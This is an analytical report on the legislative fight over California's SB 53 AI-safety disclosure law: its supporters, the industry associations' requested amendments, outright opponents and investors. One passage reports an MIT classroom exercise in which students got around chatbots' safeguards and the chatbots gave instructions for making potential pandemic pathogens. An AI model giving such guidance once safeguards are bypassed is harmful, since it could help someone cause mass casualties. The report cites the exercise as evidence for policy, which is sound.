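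The University of California's review of its lobbying, *Annual SGR Year-End Briefing 2025* (2025), described SB 53 as a bill that included the university in the CalCompute consortium and protected whistleblowers. It did not mention the published safety frameworks or incident reports, which by then were the core of the law. Its summary would have described the April bill equally well, though this doesn't show that the university was indifferent to those provisions.

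The university supported 33 bills in 2025, including SB 53, and asked Newsom to sign 12 of them. Its entry for SB 53 records support but no such request. It opposed AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decision systems, because of the costs to its health system. Its support for SB 53 was therefore not part of a general campaign to regulate AI.

The provisions for unions and the university take effect only if the Legislature appropriates funds for them, according to the enacted section reproduced by CounselStack. The state did not provide the money, and CalCompute was missing from the state budget after a review in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium with the agency's approval. The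 consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to report by 1 January 2027.

Universities have therefore kept a role in the planning, but without the funding. The unions' role is less certain, because StateScoop mentions no union representatives in the new consortium and the law's three union seats have no legal force without an appropriation. The consortium is still continuing some of the work on employment, since its report will cover training programmes that could benefit from more computing power.

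The Government Operations Agency returned to CalCompute in November 2026, recommending a publicly owned cluster where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay independent verification organisations would fund it. Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, supported this but called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of the need. He wanted communities to have more control over AI, and universities and nonprofits to have computing they could not otherwise afford. CalCompute could support both safety testing and this wider use, but the two would compete for the same machines.

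### The letter about social media

The 24 September letter to Newsom from Encode (2025), Design It For Us and 21 other organisations came from a different part of the coalition. Besides the eleven late arrivals, its signatories included Common Sense Media, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and socialmediaharms.org. No union signed it, nor did the University of California or AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research.

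The letter compared AI to social media partly because the companies that profited from social media were now leading the race to build advanced AI. This is true of Meta and Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not start as social media companies. The letter's stronger argument was that large internet companies were adding their most advanced AI to services that millions of young people already used, so any problems could reach those users quickly.

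The signatories then argued that a law like SB 53 would have shown policymakers what social media companies were doing, or refusing to do, to protect the public. Next, the letter repeated the sponsors' four comparisons with the Working Group report almost word for word. It also repeated an outdated statement that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General, as in the August version of the bill, although its opening correctly named the Office of Emergency Services.

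People who argue from catastrophic risk are warning about a rare, sudden event that may have no precedent, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, so they have to rely on tests and expert warnings. The social-media argument is based on harm that the signatories believe products in ordinary use have already done, gradually and to very many people. Because this argument does not depend on bioweapons or loss of control to make early disclosure seem worthwhile, it was useful to groups with no particular view on AI catastrophes.

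SB 53, however, covers only catastrophic risks, and its definition would exclude a chatbot that made millions of teenagers slightly more anxious. The letter described the bill as requiring plans to make sure models are "safe for the public", but companies only have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

The letter's example of Frances Haugen has the same problem. Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers. SB 53 would probably not protect an AI company employee who disclosed similar evidence, because it covers only reports of catastrophic risks and violations of the act. Other whistleblower laws might help, especially if the evidence showed that the company had broken the law.

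### What a long list could do for the bill

Most supporters had little chance to explain their support at the Assembly privacy committee's hearings. Each side got two short speeches, and everyone else could only say "whether they like the Bill or dislike the Bill", as Bauer-Kahan put it in the July transcript from CalMatters. In September, sponsors gave both of the main speeches in support. A union or a parents' group could therefore contribute little at the hearings beyond being listed as a supporter.

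The list of supporters affected how staff presented the bill to legislators. In July they described its supporters as technology advocates, although two unions had already registered. In September they named civil society and labour first. A legislator who read only the September summary would have learned that the bill had support well beyond the people who study AI catastrophes. This could have helped answer the accusation, familiar from SB 1047, that supporters had listened to only one side of the safety debate.

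There is less evidence that the list of supporters changed votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 13–0 when it had 16 supporters, and the Assembly privacy committee approved the expanded bill 10–0 in July, when it had 38. A longer list could hardly have improved either result. The staff summaries don't credit the coalition with winning over any legislator.

Growing support did not prevent cuts to the bill. Between July and September, 16 more organisations backed it, but it lost its audit requirement and its protection for contractors, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Supporters may have prevented deeper cuts, but the 34 organisations that signed the August letter had backed a stronger bill than the one Newsom received.

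## What did CalChamber, TechNet and their partners ask to have changed?

Four associations registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 53: CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association. In July 2025 CalChamber and its partners sent Wiener about a dozen requests. Most would have narrowed the bill or softened its penalties, but one would have extended it to small developers. In September they thanked him for some amendments and asked for more.

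### The associations and their members

CalChamber describes itself as the "largest, broad-based business advocate to government in California". Ronak Daylami, who represented it on SB 53, told the Assembly privacy committee that it spoke for small and large businesses. She also argued that "no one understands this technology better than our own developers", which suggests that its members include AI developers.

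TechNet and CCIA are technology trade associations. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated the bill's amendments, describes TechNet as a group representing AI companies. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, took the same position as the others but did not testify at either Assembly privacy hearing or join the September letter.

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA kept working together after SB 53 became law. In January 2026 they opposed another bill, SB 300, in a joint letter that TechNet (2026) led and CCIA published. The letter came from Daylami, Robert Boykin of TechNet and Aodhan Downey of CCIA, who had all spoken on SB 53 the previous July.

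The associations' members did not agree about everything. In the July letter on SB 53, the associations mentioned "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators not to give some companies an advantage over others. Anthropic later supported the bill under its own name, while most large developers left the public argument to their associations. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he replied that he couldn't speak for them. A company can fight a bill through an association without opposing it publicly, but the joint letters don't show which members wanted which changes.

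### Why they left room for a deal

In 2024 CalChamber led a coalition that opposed SB 1047 outright, which left little room for bargaining. In a letter published that May by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, the signatories wrote that they "must respectfully OPPOSE" the bill, partly because they thought AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no opposition to an early version of SB 53 by its hearing on 8 April. According to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), the bill was on the consent calendar, the list of uncontroversial bills that a committee approves together. Daylami later said that CalChamber had no position on that version, although it had been talking to Wiener's office since before he introduced the bill.

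The amendments of 8 July changed this, and CalChamber and its partners replied on 12 July. They described their comments as "only our initial views" and said they could not support the bill as written, but expected that amendments could resolve their objections.

The associations did not reject every bill of this kind, so sympathetic legislators could ask Wiener to settle with them. According to CalMatters' transcript of the July hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, said she would support SB 53 that day but wanted Wiener to spend the next two months working out his differences with its opponents. Assemblymember Alexandra Macedo withheld her vote and said she looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor.

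The groups also had less reason to reject SB 53 than the 2024 bill. SB 53 was a disclosure bill based on a report that Newsom had commissioned. Daylami said CalChamber needed "to be at the table".

### Requests about who should be covered

The associations began their July letter with the bill's scope. They wanted the bill to focus on the risk a model posed rather than the size of its developer. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at length.

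Under the 8 July text, a company became a "large developer" once it had trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations. It then had duties for all its foundation models, unless it explained in its protocol why some of them posed no material catastrophic risk. Boykin told the committee that this could cover small, low-risk tools simply because a large company had made them. The associations also thought the bill was too narrow, because it would not cover a smaller developer with a dangerous model.

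Wiener could resolve the first complaint by covering only models above the computing threshold, as the September text did. Resolving the second requires some test of what a model can do, regardless of who made it or how much computing they used.

The associations called computing power a poor proxy for risk and said any fixed number would soon be out of date. They quoted the Working Group's conclusion that computing thresholds, if used at all, "may function best when used as an initial filter". They did not quote the next sentence, which the committee's staff included in their own discussion. In it, the Working Group says training compute "may still be the most attractive option" among measures based on cost, because the others are hard to compare across developers.

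That sentence is a practical reason to use computing power, though it doesn't make computing power a better guide than capability. Another practical reason is that a company can estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts training, whereas it discovers many of a model's capabilities only by testing the finished product. The associations suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for capabilities, but they did not propose a benchmark or a passing score.

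Their second request was to stop the Attorney General from using regulations to redefine who the law covered. The associations accepted that the law had to adapt, but objected to giving "unfettered" authority to an office without AI expertise. They suggested that an annual review by a legislative committee might work better, but did not commit to it.

The word "unfettered" exaggerated the Attorney General's power. He could include only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and had to consider international standards, advice from industry and academics, and how easily a company could tell whether the rules applied to it. He would have needed a new law to include smaller developers. The associations criticised that limit too, because it kept the definition from reflecting all the evidence about risk. They acknowledged the tension between this criticism and their complaint that he had too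 much power, and wrote only that SB 53 had "not yet found the right approach".

### Requests about what companies must disclose

The associations wanted simpler definitions of three overlapping terms, "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident". A catastrophic risk had to involve a dangerous capability, and harm from a catastrophic risk was one kind of critical safety incident. The associations also pointed out that ordinary software can "assist in a cyberattack", which was enough to count as a dangerous capability in the July text.

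They proposed the Working Group's test of marginal risk, which is whether a model creates dangers beyond those of earlier technology, such as search engines. The committee's staff thought the bill already met that test. They wrote that a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen.

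The test was a reasonable way to improve the definitions. But the associations also suggested excluding whole categories, including blackmail, theft by deception and "cyber threats". This went well beyond the advice of the expert Working Group, which had named AI-enabled hacking as a risk with growing evidence.

Next, they objected to publishing safety protocols in "specific detail". They argued that describing how a company secures its model weights could help attackers, and compared this to a bank posting its camera positions and guard routines online. They also feared that a published protocol would tie a developer to one safety measure even after the developer had found a better one.

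The July bill already addressed much of this. A developer could make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could also change its protocol at any time, provided it published any material change with a justification within 30 days. The remaining burden was explaining each redaction and material change. The associations also wanted developers to be able to redact other confidential or proprietary information.

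They also asked Wiener to drop the new transparency report for each model. Companies could instead rely on model cards, the documents many developers already publish with a new model, and add a high-level summary of their tests and any outside assessment. This would have saved work, but the committee's staff had found that model cards vary widely in depth. Without a common minimum, a reader could still conclude that one model was safer than another only because its developer had written more about it.

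The associations' last request about disclosure was to narrow the ban on false statements. The July text banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whatever the company knew or intended. The associations wanted the ban to cover only "intentional" falsehoods, or at least only intentional or reckless ones. They had good reason to want protection for honest mistakes in a field where the evidence changes quickly. But they distinguished "intentionally" from "knowingly", and defined "intentionally" as having a conscious objective. Under that standard, a company that knew a statement was false could still argue that misleading people was not its objective.

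### Requests about employees, modified models and penalties

The July letter was fairly moderate on whistleblower protections. The associations worried that employees could abuse them and expose trade secrets. They also thought the phrase "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" risk could cover everyone who worked on trust, safety or testing.

The associations also didn't want the bill to define contractors as employees, because this could confuse contractors' legal status in other disputes. They proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors and, they wrote, achieve "the same stated end". Their July proposal would therefore have kept the protection for contractors that the September amendments removed.

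The associations also asked that the developer that first trains a model (the "upstream" developer) not be responsible for changes made by "downstream" developers, or have to report incidents involving systems it does not control. A downstream developer may fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. If the upstream developer has released the weights publicly, it may not know who is using the model or how.

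This was one of their better points, because the July bill required reports of incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models but didn't make clear when a modified model stopped counting as the developer's own. The practical burden was smaller than they suggested, though. The deadline for a report ran from when the developer discovered the incident, so a company that never heard about a problem in someone else's product would not have missed the deadline.

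They also asked for flexibility in that deadline, because a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. But the report had to include only the date, the reason the event qualified as a critical safety incident and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened. New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had recently passed, set a 72-hour deadline.

Finally, the associations wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct any violation before facing a penalty, and wanted enforcement only against material failures. A right to cure makes more sense for a missing document, which a company can publish late, than for an unreported incident, where the delay itself may be dangerous. The letter did not distinguish between the two, but the committee's July amendments did, by giving a company 30 days to correct a first violation if it had not known about the violation and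 had created no material risk.

The same amendments added the third-party audits, so the letter of 12 July did not discuss them. At the hearing four days later, Daylami said CalChamber was "heavily concerned" about them and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not improve safety. This was a weak argument against independent checks, since the company that understands a model best also has an interest in looking safe. The shortage of qualified auditors was a more serious problem, but the 2030 start date allowed for it.

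Daylami also corrected the committee's staff, who had written that the RAISE Act required audits. She said the version that passed did not. The staff left the claim about audits out of their September comparison of the two bills.

### What changed in the September letter

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote again after the amendments of 5 September, thanking Wiener for the improvements but keeping their position. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter for the second hearing and again in their Assembly floor analysis.

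| Request in July | Response in September |
|---|---|
| Decide coverage by model risk | Repeated, with criticism of the new $500 million revenue threshold |
| Remove the Attorney General's power to redefine coverage | Not mentioned |
| Simplify the definitions | Only the wording on whistleblowers criticised |
| Require less detail in safety protocols | Thanks for the changes |
| Replace new transparency reports with model cards and summaries | Thanks for the move to summaries |
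| Add an intent standard for false statements | Not mentioned |
| Limit whistleblower coverage | Replaced by an objection to any special rules for AI |
| Limit responsibility for modified models | Repeated |
| Widen the grounds for redaction | Repeated, with a request for no duty to disclose confidential information |
| Make incident deadlines flexible | Repeated |
| Allow at least 60 days to correct violations | Repeated |

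The associations were silent on some points because the amendments had left them less to ask for. The amendments had removed the Attorney General's power and exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

They also objected for the first time to the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers would send to the Office of Emergency Services. The associations thought reporting every three months was unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries could obtain the summaries.

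The danger of a leak was real, but the rest of the complaint was weaker. A developer could propose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months. The bill required the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and exempted the summaries from public records requests. The associations supported their warning with the Working Group's advice on disclosing specific vulnerabilities. That advice covered how widely and how soon to release such details after warning those who could fix them, so it is poor evidence against giving a state agency a confidential summary.

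Their complaint about penalties was better founded, though overstated. They wrote that the bill imposed "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", but $1 million was the maximum, and the amount had to depend on the violation's severity. Under the July amendments, however, an unknowing violation that created no material risk carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a company could avoid even that by correcting a first violation in time. The September text lowered the highest possible penalty but replaced the lower tiers with a single maximum, which raised the maximum penalty for a large developer that made a harmless mistake.

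Their repeated complaint about the 15-day deadline was now weaker, because the new text allowed a developer to amend its report if it learned more later. This addressed most of the worry about incomplete facts.

### The DeepSeek argument and the burden on startups

The associations said SB 53 would miss serious risks if it depended on a developer's size. Their main example of risk from small developers was DeepSeek. They argued in both letters that its success showed a small developer could build a model as capable, and potentially as dangerous, as one from a large company.

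The associations were not distorting the Working Group's report, which had used the same example. The report warned that thresholds based on developers "may inadvertently ignore key players" and could catch large companies in other industries that were only exploring AI. The second problem hardly arises under SB 53, because the revenue threshold applies only to companies that also meet the computing threshold, so a large retailer has no duties unless it trains a frontier model.

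The first problem is real, but solving it would mean imposing duties on small developers, which the same associations had warned against in 2024. CalChamber publicised an article in which Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the Working Group, wrote that SB 1047 would harm academia and "little tech". In a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024) that August, opponents stressed that the bill's effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'", and mentioned independent labs and academics. In the July 2025 letter, the associations complained that the bill left small developers out, then a few paragraphs later warned against "stifling innovation in lower-resourced environments".

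These positions could be compatible. SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53, so a company could reasonably think that the first bill should exempt small developers and the second should cover them. A good capability test would also exempt nearly all startups, because few of them train models that could help kill 50 people.

But the associations did not make that case. They proposed no lighter duties for small companies, and in July they said the bill risked "substantial compliance costs" for developers. If disclosure is expensive for Google, it would be even harder for a startup to afford. A capability test would also burden small companies, which would have to assess their models to find out whether the law applied to them.

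By September, Wiener had partly addressed the concern by giving frontier developers below the revenue threshold lighter duties. The associations still wrote that the bill covered models above the computing threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

Dixon pressed the same point at the September hearing, asking about dangerous actors that might be "under 500 million". In CalMatters' transcript, Wiener answers that he did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that he was "striking a balance". That was a fair description of the choice, which left a gap for small developers with dangerous models, particularly models that reached high capability with fewer than 10^26 operations. Removing the revenue threshold would not have brought those models under the bill.

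Large companies would have gained from the associations' approach, because it would have exempted some of their models and covered some of their smaller competitors. This helps explain why groups that usually warn about the cost of regulation complained that the bill covered too few companies, though it does not make their argument wrong or insincere.

### The claim that existing law protects whistleblowers

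The September letter objected to whistleblower protection much more broadly than the July one. The associations now argued that existing protections already covered AI and that SB 53 "unnecessarily re-writes" the law for a single industry.

As examples, the associations cited section 6310 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they said protects people who report safety violations or "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". But section 6310 is about hazards at work, and it doesn't obviously cover the risk that a model could help someone outside the company make a biological weapon. Sarbanes-Oxley is a corporate fraud law, and its whistleblower section protects employees of public companies who report fraud, not public safety hazards in general.

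The associations also wrote that existing laws "are intentionally tied to actions that are illegal", which they considered an advantage because it made clear who was protected. The sponsors and the Working Group had both described this as a gap, since dangerous conduct may be legal. At the July hearing, Bauer-Kahan gave that gap as the reason the new protections mattered.

Other industries already had their own whistleblower rules. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that those laws protect workers who report hazards even if no one has broken the law. A California law gives the same protection to workers who report unsafe patient care. The claim that existing law was enough would have been more plausible in New York, which already protected employees who reported a substantial and specific danger to public health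 or safety.

The associations had a stronger argument about uncertainty. Researchers often disagree about which experiments are dangerous, and an employer may not be able to tell in advance which complaints the law protects. The associations called the bill's phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective, but they had just cited almost identical words in the existing law that they said made SB 53 unnecessary.

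The timing of this objection is also odd. CalChamber had taken no position in the spring, when whistleblower protection was one of only two parts of the bill. By September the bill protected fewer people and used a stricter test of danger. One important extension let employees also report violations of the bill's disclosure rules, but the associations objected to having special rules for the industry at all.

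### Testimony and private talks

The three associations presented the main points of their letter at the July hearing. Boykin added that a national system might be better for incident reports, since AI incidents can cross state borders and affect several industries. They said little in September, after most of the bargaining had taken place outside the hearings. Daylami thanked Wiener, said CalChamber still had concerns and referred the committee to its letter. Boykin and Naomi Padron, who spoke for CCIA, briefly agreed with her.

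Little of the groups' lobbying is public. Wiener's staff confirmed to San Francisco Public Press that he had talked with TechNet before the vote, but a spokesperson would not name everyone involved in the late amendments. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that groups had sent to legislative committees. It withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows but does not require it to withhold them.

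Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at Encode, told the same outlet that AI companies had also pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information. Since the associations were making a similar argument, their letters alone can't show whose pressure mattered.

Organisations that lobby in California report their spending and the bills they worked on in state filings, but they do not normally divide the spending by bill. A filing that names SB 53 can therefore confirm that a group lobbied on it, but not how much money or effort the group put in.

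## Why did other technology associations oppose the bill outright?

By September 2025, five groups opposed SB 53 outright: Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Los Angeles County Business Federation (BizFed). Chamber of Progress, CTA and BSA argued in letters that the bill rested on vague ideas of risk and would force companies to reveal too much. CTA and BSA also thought audits were premature and preferred a national law. CalChamber and its partners made many of the same complaints but named the changes they wanted, while the outright opponents mostly explained their objections.

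### Who the five groups were

Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were the first to register opposition, and both were on the Assembly privacy committee's list for 16 July. Chamber of Progress must have written its letter after 8 July, because it criticised sections that Wiener added that day. It calls itself a technology industry association that wants "a more inclusive society". The parts of the letter that committee staff quoted don't name the companies that fund the group.

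The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025), which runs the annual technology trade show CES, wrote to Newsom on 12 August. In the letter, it described itself as North America's largest technology trade association, with more than 1,200 American member companies, from startups to global firms.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 21 August. (The Assembly's September list calls it the "Business Software Association"; the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) used the correct name.) BSA's letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists 40 members, including OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's Jason Kwon later said that his company had not opposed SB 53. That may be true of OpenAI's own lobbying, but BSA did oppose the bill. Most of BSA's other members are business software companies such as Zoom and Docusign, so the letter doesn't show what OpenAI wanted.

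BizFed appears only on the September lists, where Assembly staff marked its entry "UNREG", presumably short for "unregistered". Staff quoted no letter from BizFed or the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, so the two groups' reasons are unclear. The Leadership Group called for a veto of SB 1047 in 2024, but SB 53 was a much weaker bill, so the group's objections may have changed.

### Chamber of Progress and hypothetical risks

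In a letter quoted by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of "catastrophic risk" was vague and had no objective thresholds. The 8 July text, which the staff also summarized, did contain thresholds, covering only disasters that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage.

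The group's argument about probability was stronger. The definition only required a risk to be "foreseeable and material", and two careful companies could disagree about whether a small chance of helping a terrorist met that test. But the group weakened this argument by quoting the words "materially likely", which do not appear in the definition.

It also feared that companies could face liability for "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". But the bill did not punish a company for building a model with a dangerous ability. Under the July text, a company could release a model that posed a catastrophic risk as long as it published its reasons. The definition of catastrophic risk still mattered because the bill banned misleading statements about such risk, and the July text made no exception for honest mistakes.

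The letter next objected that companies would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario", including many unrealistic ones. This overstated the duty, which covered only catastrophic risks and let each company choose its own tests. The duty is also hard to call impractical, because the main companies subject to it had already promised to do something similar, as Senator Wiener's office pointed out.

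Startups had made no such promises, and the 8 July text would have covered any startup that trained a large enough model. The committee addressed this objection about a week later by amending the bill to exempt developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

To assess whether the risks were realistic, the committee's staff relied partly on companies' own reports. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Staff also described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots gave detailed instructions for making them.

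The exercise did not test whether a novice could follow those instructions, and OpenAI was forecasting. Neither is an example of the "actual, demonstrable harms" that Chamber of Progress wanted companies to focus on. But the harm from a pandemic or an attack on a power grid can't be demonstrated until the disaster has happened. Staff quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that acting on weak evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared. A disclosure law is a fairly good response to that dilemma, because it produces evidence without forbidding anything.

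### Business secrets

Chamber of Progress also objected to requiring companies to publish a detailed transparency report with each new model. It thought competitors could learn from the reports and attackers could exploit the weaknesses they described. Companies could redact sensitive passages but had to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, which the group thought might itself reveal a secret.

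The bill already allowed for this problem by requiring a company to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The company could therefore say less where an explanation would reveal the secret. At the September hearing, Wiener also cited the right to redact trade secrets as one of the bill's protections for innovation.

Redaction does not resolve the whole disagreement, because some information is embarrassing or commercially damaging without being a trade secret. Committee staff cited the Working Group's comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. Test results that make a model look dangerous could hurt its developer's sales, but the public needs those results most. Chamber of Progress was right that disclosure could reduce companies' competitive advantage, though supporters could reasonably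 consider disclosure worthwhile anyway.

### CTA's early appeal for a veto

CTA appealed to Newsom a month before the Legislature passed SB 53 and six weeks before the bill reached his desk. Its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, and its president, Kinsey Fabrizio, asked him to veto SB 53 and four other bills if they arrived "in their current form". The other four concerned automated decisions (AB 1018), the labelling of AI-generated content (AB 853), automated systems at work (SB 7) and AI in health care (SB 503).

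They warned that enacting any one of the five bills would "likely lower California's ranking" in CTA's U.S. Innovation Scorecard, which rates states on their policies for technology startups. The warning was weak evidence that the bills would harm innovation, because it was mainly about how CTA itself would judge the state, and CTA was only planning to include AI in future editions of the scorecard.

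CTA's main argument of principle was that rules this broad, for such a strategically important technology, should be federal. It feared a patchwork of state laws and pointed to New York's RAISE Act. At the September hearing, Wiener agreed that a single federal law would be ideal. But according to CalMatters' transcript, he added that Congress had "never passed even a basic data privacy law" and that he did not expect Congress to act soon. Conflicting state requirements could still be costly, but CTA's letter gave California no reason to expect a federal law soon.

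All three letters warned that SB 53 could push AI development out of California. Wiener answered that the law would apply to companies doing business in the state, wherever they were based. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas, for example, would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. This is a strong reply to the claim that the bill would put Californian companies at a disadvantage, but it doesn't address whether the bill would slow development everywhere.

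CTA was most worried about the annual third-party audits, which the July amendments had just added. It called them unworkable and said they showed that the bill had "moved in the wrong direction", but did not mention that they would begin only in 2030. The committee's staff had defended audits by comparing a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. They accepted that few qualified auditors existed but thought a legal requirement could help create a market for them.

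### BSA's more detailed objections

BSA made the best argument against the audits in any of the three letters. It doubted that the auditing industry would be ready even by that start date, because AI had nothing like the professional standards that guide auditors in accounting. Without such standards, two auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions, and the public would not know which to trust.

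BSA also warned that auditors might need access to trade secrets and personal data. Each auditor had to send the Attorney General a summary, which the committee's July amendments exempted from public records requests. The amendments also barred the Attorney General from revealing trade secrets in his annual report. BSA therefore exaggerated when it wrote that the summaries came with "no protection" for confidential information, though an auditor could still leak it.

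BSA's broadest objection was that the state should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves. It argued that the same model can help someone write a recipe or support a hospital, and that a large business has more expertise to manage the risks than an individual does. Regulating uses is sensible for many harms, such as a bad medical decision, but it works less well for catastrophic risks, because a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for. Committee staff also pointed out that the most serious risks may emerge before a company releases a model, when there are no customer uses to regulate.

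BSA called the bill "extremely prescriptive" because a safety protocol had to cover ten topics. The bill prescribed the topics but let companies decide what to do about each one.

BSA's objections to incident reporting were more practical. The July text counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, so a company would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access, even if the employee changed nothing. BSA also asked when the 15-day deadline would begin, since a company may suspect an incident long before it can confirm one. The clerical error example shows that the list of incidents was broader than supporters suggested when they called it "tightly defined". The September text excluded that example by counting unauthorised access only if it led to death or injury.

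### A cost test that was not in the bill

Chamber of Progress and CTA both criticised SB 53 for using the cost of computing to decide which models or developers to cover. The bill had used such a test in the spring (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), but not when the two groups wrote their letters.

| Version in 2025 | Which developers it covered | Letter written about it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Those that used computing worth at least $100 million to train a model | None of the three |
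| 8 July | Those that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model | Chamber of Progress attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" |
| 17 July | Those above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $100 million | CTA attacked "measuring compute capability by cost"; BSA described both tests correctly |

MultiState confirms the change, describing the July version as having a computing threshold but no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The test added later used the same $100 million figure but applied it to a company's revenue rather than its spending on training.

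Chamber of Progress may have reused an argument about the spring version of the bill. It wrote that the cost threshold determined "eligibility for protections", which makes little sense for the July version but fits the spring one, where a cost test decided which developers' employees had whistleblower protection. Yet the group had seen at least part of the July text, because it discussed the new sections and the change from "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk". CTA also knew that the July amendments had added audits. It may have confused the revenue test with a cost test, or borrowed the objection from the debates over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

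A more charitable explanation is that Chamber of Progress relied on the introductory findings in the 8 July text, which said that the computing threshold would capture only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars". But that sentence did not determine who the law covered, and the committee's amendments deleted it.

The mistake invalidates one of Chamber of Progress's arguments. The group complained that a cost threshold ignores the changing price of computing, but a threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't depend on price. Its other argument still holds, because a threshold based on operations could also include harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones. The mistake also doesn't affect the group's proposal to consider a model's capabilities and uses instead.

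The mistake suggests that neither group was trying to negotiate the exact wording of who the bill covered. BSA described both tests accurately, so the mistake does not show that outright opponents were generally careless.

The outdated argument continued to circulate because Senate staff reprinted the letter in September without correcting it. They also reprinted, uncorrected, the sponsors' July letter, which praised a power that the Attorney General no longer had. Senators who relied on these quotations would have read arguments about an earlier version of the bill.

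### Outright and conditional opposition

Opposing a bill outright lets a group reject it in principle, without suggesting that a few amendments would make it acceptable. This suited CTA, which thought the subject should be left to the federal government. But a bill's author has less reason to bargain with a group that may oppose the bill whatever he changes. CalChamber and its partners avoided this problem by making their opposition conditional.

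The difference was smaller in practice. CTA's phrase "in their current form" left room for it to accept a different bill, and it acknowledged that Wiener had engaged meaningfully with the industry. BSA offered to discuss the issues further, and its specific objections were easy to turn into amendments. In late August, Wiener said he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

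Outright opponents could also benefit from concessions made to other groups. Of the five, only Chamber of Progress spoke at the September hearing. Its representative, Alicia Priego, simply aligned her comments with those of "our fellow associations", which had just thanked Wiener for his work and kept their conditional position.

The tactic had seemed more promising in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In April of that year, O'Boyle (2024) praised the plan for CalCompute in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, written for Chamber of Progress, but concluded that the bill's problems outweighed it. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group later joined six other organisations in a public letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* quotes their argument that the harms were "theoretical" but the damage to California's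 economy would be "all too real".

None of the five appears to have made a similar public appeal after the Legislature passed SB 53. CTA's August request did not clearly apply to the final bill, because later amendments removed the audits, which were CTA's main objection. The groups may have found the new version tolerable, or lobbied Newsom privately. They may also have thought a veto unlikely, since his administration had helped negotiate the text.

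## How did venture-capital investors oppose the bill?

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned openly against SB 1047 in 2024, but neither appears on the Assembly privacy committee's July or September lists of positions on SB 53. In 2025 they opposed state regulation of AI models more generally, through an advocacy network, a constitutional argument and, in Andreessen Horowitz's case, an election fund. Their clearest criticism of SB 53 by name came after Newsom signed it.

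### What the investors had at stake

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and profit when those companies grow, so a rule that slows an AI startup can cost its investors money. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms (a16z, 2024). Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, gives new companies money and training in return for a stake.

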